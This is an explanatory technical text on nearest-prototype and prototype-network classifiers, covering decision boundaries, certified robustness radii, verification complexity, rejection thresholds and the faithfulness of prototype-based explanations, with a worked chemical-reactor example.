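Keeping all 60,000 training images as prototypes gives good accuracy but much less tolerance of changes to the input, probably because each oddly written digit sets the label for the inputs closest to it. The classifier in the last row has 4,000 prototypes, which is still too many for anyone to review in an afternoon.

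### The boundary between two prototypes

A point *x* lies on the boundary between prototypes *a* and *b* if it is equally far from both. Under Euclidean distance, this means ‖*x* − *a*‖² = ‖*x* − *b*‖². Multiplying out both sides gives ‖*x*‖² on each, which cancels, and leaves

2(*b* − *a*) · *x* = ‖*b*‖² − ‖*a*‖²

No squares of *x* remain, so the boundary is flat. It is a straight line for two measurements, a plane for three, and a hyperplane for more. It passes through the midpoint of the segment joining the prototypes, at right angles to that segment. For prototypes at (0,0) and (4,0), the equation is 8*x*₁ = 16, which gives the vertical line *x*₁ = 2.

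For the reactor's two stored runs, "shut down" at 190 °C and 9.5 bar and "continue" at 170 °C and 8.5 bar, the boundary is 20*T* + *P* = 3,609. At 9 bar, the reactor shuts down above 180 °C, and each extra bar lowers that limit by only 0.05 °C, so pressure has almost no effect on the class. If the plant records pressure in kilopascals, each extra bar lowers the limit by 500 °C, and the class depends almost entirely on pressure. This is why the state at 182 °C and 8.6 bar changed class when the unit changed. A designer might instead decide that 10 °C should count as much as 1 bar, which makes the boundary *T*/5 + *P* = 45. Each extra bar then lowers the limit by a reasonable 5 °C, and the state at 182 °C and 8.6 bar lies exactly on the boundary. The reactor examples below use this scale.

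With more prototypes, each has a cell, the set of points closer to it than to any other prototype. The decision boundary consists of the flat pieces where cells of different classes meet. Unlike a tree's thresholds, each piece usually involves all the measurements, so it is hard to read.

*Prototype-pairs Decomposition for Extracting Simple and Meaningful Rules* (Blachnik, Kordos and Dąbrowski, 2025) extracts rules by pairing nearby prototypes of opposite classes, assigning each training case to a pair, and learning a small decision tree for each pair's region. On six datasets, rules with 3 to 6 conditions did about as well as ordinary trees whose rules had about 9. The paper reports 7 to 26 rules where ordinary trees needed 185 to 882, but the smaller figures must be averages per region, since one dataset has 33 regions and an average of 15 rules. That makes about 500 rules in total for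 that dataset, against 882 for the ordinary tree, and on two of the six datasets the new method has more rules in total than the ordinary tree. The method therefore makes individual decisions easier to explain but does not reliably make the whole classifier shorter.

### How far an input can move

A certified radius is a distance around an input within which the classifier's answer provably doesn't change. The quickest way to get one uses only the two distances that the classifier has already computed. If an input moves by *r*, its distance to any prototype changes by at most *r*. The distance to the nearest prototype of its own class can therefore grow by at most *r*, and the distance to the nearest prototype of another class can shrink by at most *r*. The gap between them closes by at most 2*r*, so the answer can't change while *r* is less than

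(distance to the nearest other-class prototype − distance to the nearest own-class prototype) / 2

*Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann) proves this margin bound for a broad family of distance measures and shows that it is tight, meaning that for some inputs it equals the true distance to the boundary.

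The same margin bound also applies to errors in the prototypes, and earlier researchers originally defined it in those terms. If every stored run might be off by up to *s* and the new reading by up to *r*, the answer still holds as long as *r* + *s* is less than the margin bound. An auditor who doubts both the old logs and the current sensors can therefore account for errors in both with one calculation.

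Under Euclidean distance and with only two prototypes, the exact radius is the distance from the input to the hyperplane:

(*d*₂² − *d*₁²) / (2*D*)

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the distances to the nearer and farther prototype, and *D* is the distance between the two. For prototypes at (0,0) and (4,0):

| Input | *d*₁ | *d*₂ | Margin bound | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
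| (1,2) | 2.24 | 3.61 | 0.68 | 1 |
| (1,10) | 10.05 | 10.44 | 0.20 | 1 |

All three inputs are 1 away from the boundary at *x*₁ = 2, but the margin bound is smaller for inputs farther from the line through the prototypes. The exact radius equals the margin bound times (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/*D*. That factor is 1 when the input lies on the segment between the prototypes, and it grows when both prototypes are far from the input compared with the distance between them. An input with hundreds of measurements is usually far from every prototype, so the margin bound can be much smaller than the exact radius.

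Engineers often want to allow for a separate error in each sensor reading. To do this, the formula replaces *D* with the sum of the absolute differences between the two prototypes' measurements. On the chosen scale, for example, a reactor state of 170 °C and 8 bar has squared distances of 0.25 and 6.25 to the two stored runs, which differ by 2 in temperature and 1 in pressure. The radius is 6/(2 × 3) = 1, so the answer stays "continue" even if the thermometer is wrong by almost 10 °C and the pressure gauge by almost 1 bar at the same time. An auditor can compare these tolerances with the calibration records.

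### The exact radius with many prototypes

When a class has several prototypes, an input that crosses one hyperplane may only enter the cell of another prototype of its own class. Suppose the class of (0,0) has a second prototype at (4,2), and (4,0) is still the only prototype of the other class. The input (1,2) changes class only if it moves closer to (4,0) than to either of the other prototypes. Being closer to (4,0) than to (0,0) requires *x*₁ > 2, and being closer to it than to (4,2) requires *x*₂ < 1. The nearest point on the boundary of this region is the corner at (2,1), so the exact radius is 1.41. The margin bound is still 0.68, and the distance to each hyperplane is 1.

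In the general case, an algorithm finds, for each prototype of another class, the point closest to the input that is at least as near to that prototype as to every prototype of the input's own class. Each of these conditions restricts the point to one side of a hyperplane, so the search is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. The smallest distance from the input to any of these points is the exact radius.

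Voráček and Hein's classifier has 3,600 prototypes of other classes for each digit, which would require solving 3,600 quadratic programs. Lower bounds that are quick to compute make most of these unnecessary, because a prototype whose lower bound exceeds the smallest distance found so far can't determine the radius. For about a third of the correctly classified digits, the lower bound was already exact. The rest needed fewer than two quadratic programs each, on average.

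| Method | Mean radius proved on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Margin bound | 0.39 |
| Distances to hyperplanes | 1.86 |
| Same, using the fact that brightness stays between 0 and 1 | 1.96 |
| Exact calculation | 1.99 |

The choice of verification method can strongly affect a published safety figure. Saralajew and colleagues used the margin bound to certify that, for 34.4% of test digits, their GLVQ classifier was right despite any change up to 1.58. Voráček and Hein calculated the exact figure for the same classifier as 67.1%. An auditor who saw only the first figure would have greatly underestimated the classifier's robustness. The exact calculation took about half a second per digit, very roughly an hour for the whole test set, whereas the hyperplane bounds took 33 seconds. Both methods should be fast for a controller with a few prototypes and a few sensors.

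### When the exact radius is hard to compute

Two distance measures are common besides the Euclidean one: the sum of the absolute differences between measurements, and the largest of those differences. A designer can use any of the three to classify and any of the three to describe the possible changes, which gives nine pairings. Voráček and Hein determined how hard the exact radius is to compute for each pairing, assuming that every measurement has a fixed range.

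The calculation takes polynomial time if the classifier uses Euclidean distance, with any of the three measures of change, or if the classifier adds up the differences and the change is limited by its largest part. The other five pairings are NP-hard: a classifier that adds up the differences, with the change limited by the sum of its parts or by its Euclidean length, and a classifier that uses the largest difference, with any of the three limits.

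For classifiers that measure distance by adding up differences, finding the smallest change to an input that alters its classification can be hard even with only two prototypes. The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which one must choose items with enough total value without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose both prototypes have a higher temperature than the input. Raising the input's temperature at first brings it equally closer to both, so neither gains an advantage. The prototype with the higher temperature gains an advantage only once the input's temperature passes that of the other prototype. Each measurement is therefore like an item whose weight is the size of the change. It is useful only if nearly the full change is made, so finding the smallest change that alters the classification means choosing the best set of measurements to change.

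When a prototype classifier measures distance by the largest difference in any single feature, verifying its boundary is easy with two prototypes but hard with many. The hardness proof resembles Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's proof for rule lists, except that each constraint in a logic problem becomes a prototype instead of a rule. These prototypes all belong to one class, and a single additional prototype belongs to the other. An input can be at least as close to that single prototype as to any of the others only if it satisfies every constraint.

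NP-hardness means that an exact check can't be guaranteed in advance to finish in a reasonable time, though it may well do so on the classifier at hand. A quick-to-compute lower bound is valid whether or not the exact check finishes, and it can be enough. If the gauges can be wrong by up to 0.5 and the bound proves a radius of at least 0.6, there is no need to compute the exact value.

Lower bounds can also nearly determine the share of inputs that are safe when combined with attacks, which are programs that search for a small change that alters the answer. The bound gives a minimum for that share, and successful attacks give a maximum. For a GLVQ classifier that uses the largest difference as its distance, one of the NP-hard cases, Voráček and Hein proved that at least 80.76% of test digits are safe against changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, and their attacks showed that at most 81.04%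 are. Earlier methods had left a gap of 4.2 percentage points.

### Would exact regions make a plant easier to validate?

In 2018 Saralajew and colleagues wrote that they believed safety-critical functions would be much clearer to verify and validate, and therefore more widely accepted, if someone could describe exactly the regions where a classifier always gives the same answer. They didn't test this on a safety case. For Euclidean prototypes, an exact description exists because each prototype's cell, the set of points closest to it, has flat sides.

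The description does make some proofs easy. To verify that the reactor never continues above 200 °C, a program can check whether the cell of any "continue" prototype contains a state above that temperature. All the conditions are linear, so a solver can do this quickly even with thousands of prototypes. The classifier with two stored runs fails the check. At 210 °C and 2 bar, *T*/5 + *P* is 44, just under the threshold of 45, so the reactor continues. The reactor's rule list passed the same check because one of its thresholds was on temperature alone, whereas in this classifier a low pressure can offset a high temperature. Knowing the exact regions made the fault easy to find, which supports the claim, but fixing it requires a different classifier.

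Published results mostly report something weaker, the share of test inputs that have a certified radius of a given size. These radii don't cover the space between the tested inputs. Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 reactor states and proves a radius of 1 around each. If flow, temperature and pressure each have a range of 20 on the chosen scale, the possible states fill a cube of volume 8,000. A ball of radius 1 has a volume of about 4.2, so the tests cover at most 52% of the cube, even if no balls overlap. With six such sensors, they cover at most 0.008% of the possible states. An auditor who wants to verify a property for every state should therefore ask for a check of the cells.

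A certified radius also doesn't show that the classification is correct. In tests, researchers count the radius only for correctly classified inputs, but a running plant has no labels to identify them. There, the formula also gives a misclassified input a radius, which is large if the input is deep inside the wrong cell.

Prototype classifiers also make it harder to prove properties of a whole control loop. A decision tree's thresholds cut the boxes used in reachability analysis into smaller boxes, but a sloping hyperplane between prototypes cuts them into more complicated shapes, which the program has to track or risk more false alarms.

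### Choosing the distance

To compute distances, someone has to decide how many degrees of temperature count as much as one bar of pressure. A common method is to divide each measurement by its spread in the training data, which removes the effect of units. But the spread reflects how operators ran the plant. If they held the pressure within 0.1 bar, a harmless change of 0.3 bar will look large. A dangerous change in temperature can also look small if that temperature has always varied widely.

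Another remedy is to learn the distance along with the prototypes. Generalized matrix LVQ (GMLVQ) multiplies all measurements by a matrix *Ω* before it compares them:

*d*(*x*, *w*) = ‖*Ω*(*x* − *w*)‖

Training adjusts *Ω* to give more weight to measurements that separate the classes. People can inspect the product *ΩᵀΩ* to see the weight of each measurement and each pair of measurements. Researchers have used this method on steroid measurements to tell malignant adrenal tumours from benign ones.

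Learned distances can also make a classifier fragile. In 2019 experiments on MNIST, Saralajew and colleagues attacked several kinds of prototype classifier and recorded the smallest change to each image that altered the classifier's answer, counting zero for digits it already misclassified.

| Method | Prototypes per class | Accuracy | Median smallest change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 1 | 83% | 1.5 |
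| GLVQ | 128 | 95% | 2.1 |
| GMLVQ | 1 | 88% | 0.5 |
| GMLVQ | 49 | 93% | 0.6 |

With one prototype per class, the learned distance raised accuracy by five points but cut the median change to a third. Attacks can miss smaller changes, so these figures are upper limits on the true radii, but the difference is large. GMLVQ is trained for a wide margin after multiplication by *Ω*, which may be narrow in the original measurements. If *Ω* multiplies pressure by 10, a margin of 1 shrinks to 0.1 bar. An auditor should therefore ask for the radius in bar and degrees. It can still be calculated exactly, because multiplying by a matrix keeps the boundary between two prototypes flat.

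Some inputs have no good distance of this kind. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Voráček and Hein's Euclidean classifier was right only 49.2% of the time, while certified neural networks reached about 77%. Designers often have a neural network transform such inputs first, but the certificate then covers only the transformed values, as Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) point out in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*.

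### Inputs unlike any prototype

A nearest-prototype classifier assigns a class to every input, however far the input is from any prototype. With prototypes at (0,0) and (4,0), an input at (−100,0) gets the class of (0,0), though it resembles neither. Its exact radius is 102, the distance to the boundary at x = 2. Impossible readings can therefore have the largest certified radii, so a large radius is not evidence that the training data included similar inputs.

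The usual remedy is a rejection threshold. If the nearest prototype is more than a set distance away, the classifier assigns no class and the system takes a fallback action, such as alerting an operator. A threshold also makes some properties easier to prove. Suppose the reactor continues only within a distance of 1.5 of the "continue" run at 170 °C, and shuts down if the input is rejected. Since 1.5 on this scale is 15 °C, the reactor can never continue above 185 °C. A threshold can also catch hazards that nobody listed, such as the state at 150 °C and 30 bar in which the rule list kept the reactor running.

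The same threshold also causes false alarms, such as rejecting a state of 150 °C and 8.5 bar, which is probably just a cool reactor. A designer can add prototypes for cool states or raise the threshold, but a higher threshold also accepts more hot states. Shutting down also carries risk, since the plant has to start again afterwards, and the Texas City explosion happened during a restart. A drone in flight may have no safe action to fall back on.

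The trade-off between errors and rejections can also be set during training. One method Saralajew and colleagues tried in 2018 gives each a penalty and minimises the total. If the penalty for an error is 100 times that for a rejection, rejecting an input has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of an error is over 1%. But the program has to estimate that chance from training data, which contain hardly any examples of unfamiliar inputs.

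A classifier can also reject inputs with a small margin to guard against borderline cases and small manipulations. If it accepts only inputs with a margin bound over 0.5, no accepted input can have been produced by changing an input of another class by less than 0.5. But the input at (−100,0) has a margin bound of 2 and would still be accepted, so a system that needs both kinds of protection needs both thresholds.

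Distance thresholds become less sensitive to a change in any single sensor as the number of sensors grows. Suppose a plant has 100 sensors, each of which normally differs from the nearest prototype by about 1. The normal Euclidean distance is then about 10. If one sensor moves to a dangerous difference of 4, the distance rises only to about 10.7, which could easily be ordinary variation. A limit on that sensor alone would catch the problem at once, so it may be worth applying a few such rules before the prototype classifier.

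## Deep networks that compare an input with training examples

Comparing photographs pixel by pixel works badly because a slight camera movement changes nearly every pixel, and photographs of two different birds against the same blue sky can agree on most pixels. This probably explains why Euclidean prototype classifiers did badly on small colour photographs in Voráček and Hein's experiments.

Designers therefore often add a neural network that turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that the classifier compares embeddings instead of pixels. The explanation still shows people pictures, with a claim such as "this is a snowy road because it resembles that snowy road". But the classifier measures resemblance as the distance between embeddings, which people can't read, so it takes some work to find out whether the resemblance people see is why the classifier chose that label.

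### Whole images as prototypes

The classifier in Angelov and Soares (2019), *Towards Explainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)*, compares whole images. It resembles the inferential sensors that Angelov helped develop for chemical plants, whose rules have real operating points at their centres. Training goes as follows:

1. VGG-VD-16, a network that other researchers had already trained to recognise objects, turns each image into 4,096 numbers. The program rescales them to lie between 0 and 1.
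2. The program takes the images of each class one at a time. The first image becomes a prototype.
3. For each later image *x*, the program computes a density, *D*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + ‖*x* − *μ*‖²/*σ*²), where *μ* is the class's average embedding and *σ*² is its variance. An image at the average has density 1, an image *σ* away has 1/2, and an image 2*σ* away has 1/5.
4. If the image's density is at least as high as that of every existing prototype, or no higher than that of any of them, it becomes a new prototype. Otherwise it joins the group of the nearest prototype.
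5. The prototypes of a class form a rule, such as "if the image resembles prototype 1 or prototype 2 or prototype 3, then it is a daylight scene". A new image gets the class of the prototype it resembles most.

Training is quick because the program doesn't retrain the network. Training on 4,656 photographs of roads took about four seconds on an ordinary computer. The accuracy was 99.59%, compared with 99.51% for VGG-VD-16 itself, a difference of less than one image per test set. These scores are from 2019 and are now only of historical interest.

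The program shortens the rules by merging neighbouring groups of the same class. On the road photographs this left 27 merged groups, while an earlier version of the method had 521 prototypes. But a merged group can contain several prototypes, and only the closest one decides the class, so an auditor still needs the full list of prototypes.

Angelov and Soares describe the prototypes as peaks of the data density, but step 4 also selects images with unusually low density. These images help the classifier recognise rare cases, but they are atypical of their class. The choice of prototypes also depends on the order of the images, since the first one always becomes a prototype.

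A bigger problem is that a prototype's numbers can drift away from its picture. When an image joins a group, the program moves the prototype's numbers towards that image's numbers but keeps displaying the same picture. The update is presumably meant to be a running average, although the weights in the printed formula don't add up to 1. With a running average, after nine more images join, the picture has only a tenth of the weight in the numbers that the classifier uses. An auditor can measure the drift by running the picture through the network and comparing the result with the stored numbers.

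Some prototypes in the successor to xDNN are lists of numbers that don't come from any photograph. Angelov and Soares (2020), in *Towards Deep Machine Reasoning*, wanted every class to have the same number of prototypes. For a class with too few, the program picks two neighbouring examples near an existing prototype, adds random noise to both, and creates a new point somewhere between them. In fault detection, which they give as an example of unbalanced data, the small classes are the faults, so the program is most likely to generate artificial prototypes for the classes where an engineer would most want to see real examples.

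### Patches as prototypes

ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares parts of images. Its network divides an image into a grid, often 7 by 7, and produces an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each cell. A prototype is a list of the same length, and each class usually starts with ten prototypes.

To classify an image, the program measures the distance *d* from each prototype to each cell and converts it into a similarity. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, give the formula as

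similarity = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + *ε*))

where *ε* is a small constant. If *ε* is 0.0001, the similarity is about 9.2 for a perfect match, 0.7 at a distance of 1 and 0.1 at a distance of 3, so only very close matches count for much. The highest similarity in any cell is the prototype's activation. The program then computes a score for each class by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results, and the class with the highest score wins.

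The activation depends only on the best match, wherever it is in the grid. If the network produced the same embeddings in a different arrangement, with the beak below the feet, the scores would be the same.

ProtoPNet avoids xDNN's drift by projecting its prototypes. As Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, the program replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest patch among the training images of its class:

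*p* ← the patch embedding *F* that minimises ‖*p* − *F*‖

After projection, each prototype exactly matches the embedding of a real patch. Training the network further breaks this match because it changes the patch's embedding. An auditor should therefore check that projection came after the last change to the network.

### When the closest match does not decide the class

ProtoPNet explains an answer by showing the prototypes with the highest activations. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented example to show that these prototypes may not determine the class. The classifier in the example has five prototypes and tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. The names in the table are only for the reader, since the network's prototypes have no names.

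| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, photo A | Activation, photo B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The royal's beak is the best match in both photos, with an activation of 8. For photo A, the emperor score is 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal score is 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the answer is "royal". For photo B, the emperor score is 60 + 70 + 7 = 137, so the answer is "emperor". If the program shows only the best match, it gives the same explanation for both answers, "because it has a royal's beak".

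Rule-list explanations that give only the rule that fired have the same fault. For photo A, the explanation leaves out that the signs of an emperor are weak.

### Computing a sufficient set

For a prototype network, a sufficient reason consists of facts about the input's similarities to prototypes. The simplest method in the 2025 paper lists prototypes from highest activation to lowest, so every unlisted activation must lie between zero and the lowest listed one. It then computes the worst case for the winning class within those limits. If that class still wins, the listed facts are sufficient.

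For photo A, the program starts with the royal's beak at 8. The other activations could be anything from 0 to 8. In the worst case, the crests are at 0 and the other three prototypes are at 8. "Emperor" then gets 216 points and "royal" 120, so the beak alone does not guarantee the answer "royal".

Next, the program adds the emperor's neck patch, which has an activation of 3, so the remaining activations can't exceed 3. The worst case now gives "emperor" 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 points and "royal" 15 + 80 = 95. "Royal" wins, so these two facts and the statement that no other prototype exceeds 3 are together sufficient. An explanation listing only evidence for the winner would have omitted the second fact, which concerns the species that lost.

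Other methods use the distances from prototypes to individual cells. One recorded distance limits many others. If a cell is at distance 1 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from prototype B, then the cell must be between 4 and 6 from B, and its similarity to B can't exceed about 0.06. Two recorded distances can set tighter limits. If a cell is at distance 5 from each of two prototypes that are 8 apart, it must lie on a circle or sphere of radius 3 around their midpoint, which restricts its distance to every other prototype.

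These methods add cell-prototype pairs until they can prove the answer, then try removing each pair and leave it out if the proof still works. This takes polynomial time and needs no solver. Pixel-level explanations are much harder to compute because they require reasoning about the whole network. The quicker methods treat each cell's embedding as given, so they explain how the classifier gets from embeddings to a class but not how the network gets from pixels to embeddings.

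### How large the sets become

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of several standard image datasets. The table shows the average number of prototypes the simplest method needed to prove an answer.

| Images | Accuracy | Prototypes at the start | Needed for a correct answer | Needed for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 90% | 1,960 | 12 | 141 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 83% | 100 | 37 | 62 |
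| Cats and dogs | 82% | 370 | 68 | 123 |
| Flowers | 72% | 1,020 | 194 | 526 |
| Birds | 84% | 2,000 | 217 | 352 |

Few people would read 217 comparisons to check the classification of one bird. Soria and colleagues accept that sets this large are arguably not interpretable, but they regard this as a finding about prototype networks rather than a weakness of their method.

They also conclude that nearly all of the original explanations, with about ten prototypes each, are misleading for these models. The averages don't quite establish that, because correct answers about cars needed 12 prototypes on average, so ten may have been enough for many of them. The method also considers every combination of activations within its limits, including some that perhaps no image could produce. Like the oversized boxes in reachability analysis, this can cause false alarms, where a set fails the test but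 is sufficient for real images. But for the birds, where the average is 217, it is hard to believe that ten prototypes are usually enough.

The methods based on distances to cells gave even longer explanations for large images. On a sample of five bird photographs per class, the first of these methods needed 671 pairs of a cell and a prototype to explain a correct answer and 98,000 to explain a wrong one. The 98,000 pairs are all the possible combinations of 49 cells and 2,000 prototypes, so the explanation of a wrong answer is a complete list of the classifier's measurements.

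Wrong answers probably need more facts because they often score only slightly higher than the runner-up, so the proof has to fix almost every activation to rule the runner-up out. Soria and colleagues suggest treating a large set as a warning that the answer may be unreliable. This would be valuable in a running plant, where there are no labels to identify errors. However, the averages don't show how many correct answers would also trigger the warning. The gap between the two highest scores might work just as well, and the classifier has already computed those scores.

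### Other ways to measure similarity

Many newer prototype networks don't use ordinary distance, so Soria and colleagues extended their proofs in 2026. For each type of network, they needed a way to calculate limits on the other similarities from one known similarity.

- TesNet compares directions by the cosine of the angle between them. Cosines don't obey the triangle inequality, but angles do. If a patch is 20° from prototype A, and A is 60° from B, the patch is between 40° and 80° from B, so its cosine similarity to B is between 0.17 and 0.77.
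- In PIP-Net, the similarities within each cell add up to 1. If one prototype has a similarity of 0.9, all the others share the remaining 0.1.
- Gaussian prototypes each have their own width, and a distance counts for less if the prototype is wide. Multiplying by the width recovers the ordinary distance, after which the earlier method applies.
- ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average similarity over the image from its highest. A prototype that matches grass everywhere then scores less than one that matches a single beak. The lowest possible score is the lowest possible maximum minus the highest possible average.

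They trained one network of each type on the bird photographs and again counted the prototypes that the simplest method needed.

| Network | Accuracy | Average number needed |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| Gaussian prototypes | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |

PIP-Net's advantage probably comes from its weights, which are never negative and mostly zero, so most prototypes have no effect on a given class. A designer who wants short proofs can therefore choose this kind of network, apparently with little loss of accuracy. But the number of prototypes needed varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 38 around the average of 18, so some answers must have needed far more. The smaller differences in the table may not be meaningful either, because retraining alone may change the average considerably. The ProtoPNet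 in the 2025 experiments needed 239 prototypes on the same collection.

The more precise methods were often too slow. They timed out on the bird images for TesNet and the Gaussian prototypes. For ProtoPNet, the method that intersects spheres averaged 41 minutes per image.

Soria and colleagues recommend comparing networks by relative size, which is the number of facts in an explanation divided by the largest number possible. This seems a poor guide to whether a person can read the explanation. For PIP-Net on cats and dogs, one method gave 30 facts, or 4% of its maximum, and another gave 190 facts, or 0.1% of a much larger maximum. The list of 190 is far better by relative size, but anyone checking the answer would prefer the list of 30.

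### What a highlighted patch can leave out

ProtoPNet's explanations usually mark the patch that matched a prototype. The mark shows which cell of the network's final grid matched best, but the match can depend on pixels well outside that patch. Each layer typically combines a cell with its neighbours. After ten layers that each reach one cell further in every direction, a cell's embedding can depend on a region 21 cells wide. Networks also shrink the grid between layers, which makes the region even wider. For the small photographs in Soria and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the final grid had just one cell, so each "patch" was the whole image.

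A simple check is to change the pixels outside the marked patch and see whether the similarity score changes. If it does, the explanation has left out part of the evidence. For example, a classifier may appear to recognise a valve by its handle when it has also used the colour of the wall behind it.

Several prototypes can also show the same thing. Jia and colleagues call this prototype collapse and attribute it to training. Towards the end of training, the embeddings of all images in a class move closer to the class average, which then becomes the best position for every prototype of that class. If an explanation lists ten matching prototypes that are nearly identical, it counts one piece of evidence ten times. The argument describes the limit of very long training, so an auditor has to measure how far any particular network has collapsed.

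Earlier repairs penalised prototypes for being similar, but the pressure to classify well could outweigh the penalty. Jia and colleagues instead require the prototypes of each class to be at right angles to one another, which makes it impossible for them to coincide. The score for a patch with embedding *f* is

*σ*₁(*u*₁ · *f*)² + *σ*₂(*u*₂ · *f*)² + … + *σ*ₖ(*u*ₖ · *f*)²

where each *u* is a prototype of length 1 and each *σ* is a learned weight. The weights can fall to exactly zero, which removes prototypes that a class doesn't need.

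This repair creates a different problem for the explanation. Suppose there are two prototypes with weights of 1, and *f* is (3, 4). If the prototypes point along the two axes, the score is 9 + 16 = 25, and two parts seem to have matched. Rotating both prototypes together until one points along *f* gives a score of 25 + 0 = 25, but now only one part seems to have matched. The classifier gives the same answers either way, so its accuracy can't be used to choose between the explanations.

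Unequal weights reduce this ambiguity but don't remove it. Jia and colleagues therefore add two penalties during training, one for prototypes that respond to large areas and one for prototypes that respond to the same area. They report better accuracy and more faithful explanations than those of earlier prototype networks. But the parts a reader sees depend partly on these penalties, and two prototypes at right angles in the embedding may still look alike to a person.

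### Small changes that move an embedding far

A network's measure of similarity between images can differ greatly from a person's. Khan and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and added a nearest-prototype classifier with one prototype per class. They then used an attack to look for the smallest change to each photograph that altered its predicted class. The changes it found had an average Euclidean length of 0.19. Spread evenly over the 3,072 brightness values in a photograph, that is less than one step per value on the usual 256-level scale. A person would see the same picture, but the classifier would report that it most resembles a prototype of another class.

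A certified radius in the embedding, such as the one the margin bound gives, doesn't rule this out, because it covers only small changes to the embedding, and a small change to the input may change the embedding a lot.

To carry the guarantee back to the input, someone has to limit how much the network stretches distances. Let *φ*(*x*) be the embedding of *x*, and suppose that for every other input *y*

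‖*φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*y*)‖ ≤ *L* ‖*x* − *y*‖

The number *L* is called a Lipschitz constant. Khan and colleagues prove that if the answer can't change within a distance *ε* of the embedding *φ*(*x*), then it can't change within a distance *ε*/*L* of the input *x*. This follows because any input *y* within *ε*/*L* of *x* has an embedding within *L* × *ε*/*L* = *ε* of *φ*(*x*), where the answer is the same.

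Suppose a network reads the example reactor's temperature, and its embedding moves by 5 when the temperature rises from 180.0 to 180.1 °C. *L* is then at least 5/0.1 = 50 per degree, so a certified radius of 2 in the embedding guarantees at most 2/50 = 0.04 °C, which is too small to be useful with an ordinary thermometer. If the embedding never moved by more than 0.5 per degree, the same radius would guarantee 4 °C. If *L* is unknown, the radius guarantees nothing about the temperature.

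A small *L* isn't enough by itself, because dividing every number in the embedding by 100 makes both *L* and *ε* a hundred times smaller and leaves *ε*/*L* unchanged. A network that gave every input the same embedding would have an *L* of zero but couldn't tell classes apart.

Computing the smallest valid *L* is NP-hard even for networks with two layers. Any proven upper bound still gives a valid guarantee, but if the bound is much too large, the guaranteed distance may be too small to be useful.

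### Training a network to stretch less

Khan and colleagues tried to keep *L* small through training. For each training image *x*, their program adds random noise to make a neighbour *y*, then adds a penalty of

max(0, ‖*φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*y*)‖² − *L*²‖*x* − *y*‖²)

so the network pays only when it stretches that pair by more than the target *L*, which they set at 0.032. They then freeze the network and train one prototype per class. Each prototype starts as a real image, but training changes its pixels. People can look at the result, though it is no longer a training example.

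The classifier correctly identified 52.9% of MNIST's handwritten digits under an attack that could change every pixel by up to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models trained without the penalty were almost never right under the same attack. The results on CIFAR-10 were less encouraging.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack, ordinary training | 97.8% | 79.2% |
| Accuracy without an attack, with the penalty | 98.1% | 76.5% |
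| Average smallest change found, ordinary training | 1.57 | 0.194 |
| Average smallest change found, with the penalty | 2.93 | 0.194 |
| Sampled pairs stretched by more than 0.032 | 25% | 95% |
| Average stretch of sampled pairs | 0.028 | 0.081 |

The bottom two rows show why 0.032 can't be used as *L* in the theorem, which needs a limit that holds for every neighbour of an input. The network exceeded the target even on many of the pairs used in training. Suppose a photograph in CIFAR-10 has a margin *ε* of 0.1. Dividing by 0.032 suggests that the photograph can change by 3.1 without affecting the answer. Dividing by the average stretch of 0.081 cuts this to 1.2, and the largest stretch, which sets the real limit, could be much greater than the average. Khan and colleagues call their robustness "empirical rather than certified".

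Making the penalty stronger doesn't solve the problem. On a set of larger photographs, raising its weight from 1 to 100 reduced the share of pairs stretched beyond the limit from 98% to 13%, but accuracy fell from 76% to 31%.

The figure of 52.9% also depends on how strong the attack is. Khan and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein tested 49 published defences with a stronger set of attacks and got lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one. In their early experiments, Khan and colleagues mistakenly included the training penalty in the quantity that the attack was designed to increase, which made the classifier look much more robust than it was. An auditor given such a result should ask exactly what quantity the attack was designed to increase.

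### Certificates in a perceptual distance

In 2022, Voráček and Hein avoided the need for *L* by measuring distances between inputs with LPIPS, which other researchers had designed to match human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. To compute it, a program runs two images through a fixed neural network, rescales the outputs of several layers, and takes the Euclidean distance between the results. The LPIPS distance between two images is by definition the distance between their embeddings, so a certified radius in the embedding is also a certified radius in LPIPS, with no stretching to account for.

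On CIFAR-10, their classifier labelled 80.3% of the photographs correctly. For 40.5% of the photographs, they proved that it was right and would stay right after any change up to a set LPIPS distance. Their best attack within that distance left it right on 70.3%, so its worst-case accuracy there is between 40.5% and 70.3%. A neural network that other researchers had trained to resist such changes was right on at most 9.8% under attack.

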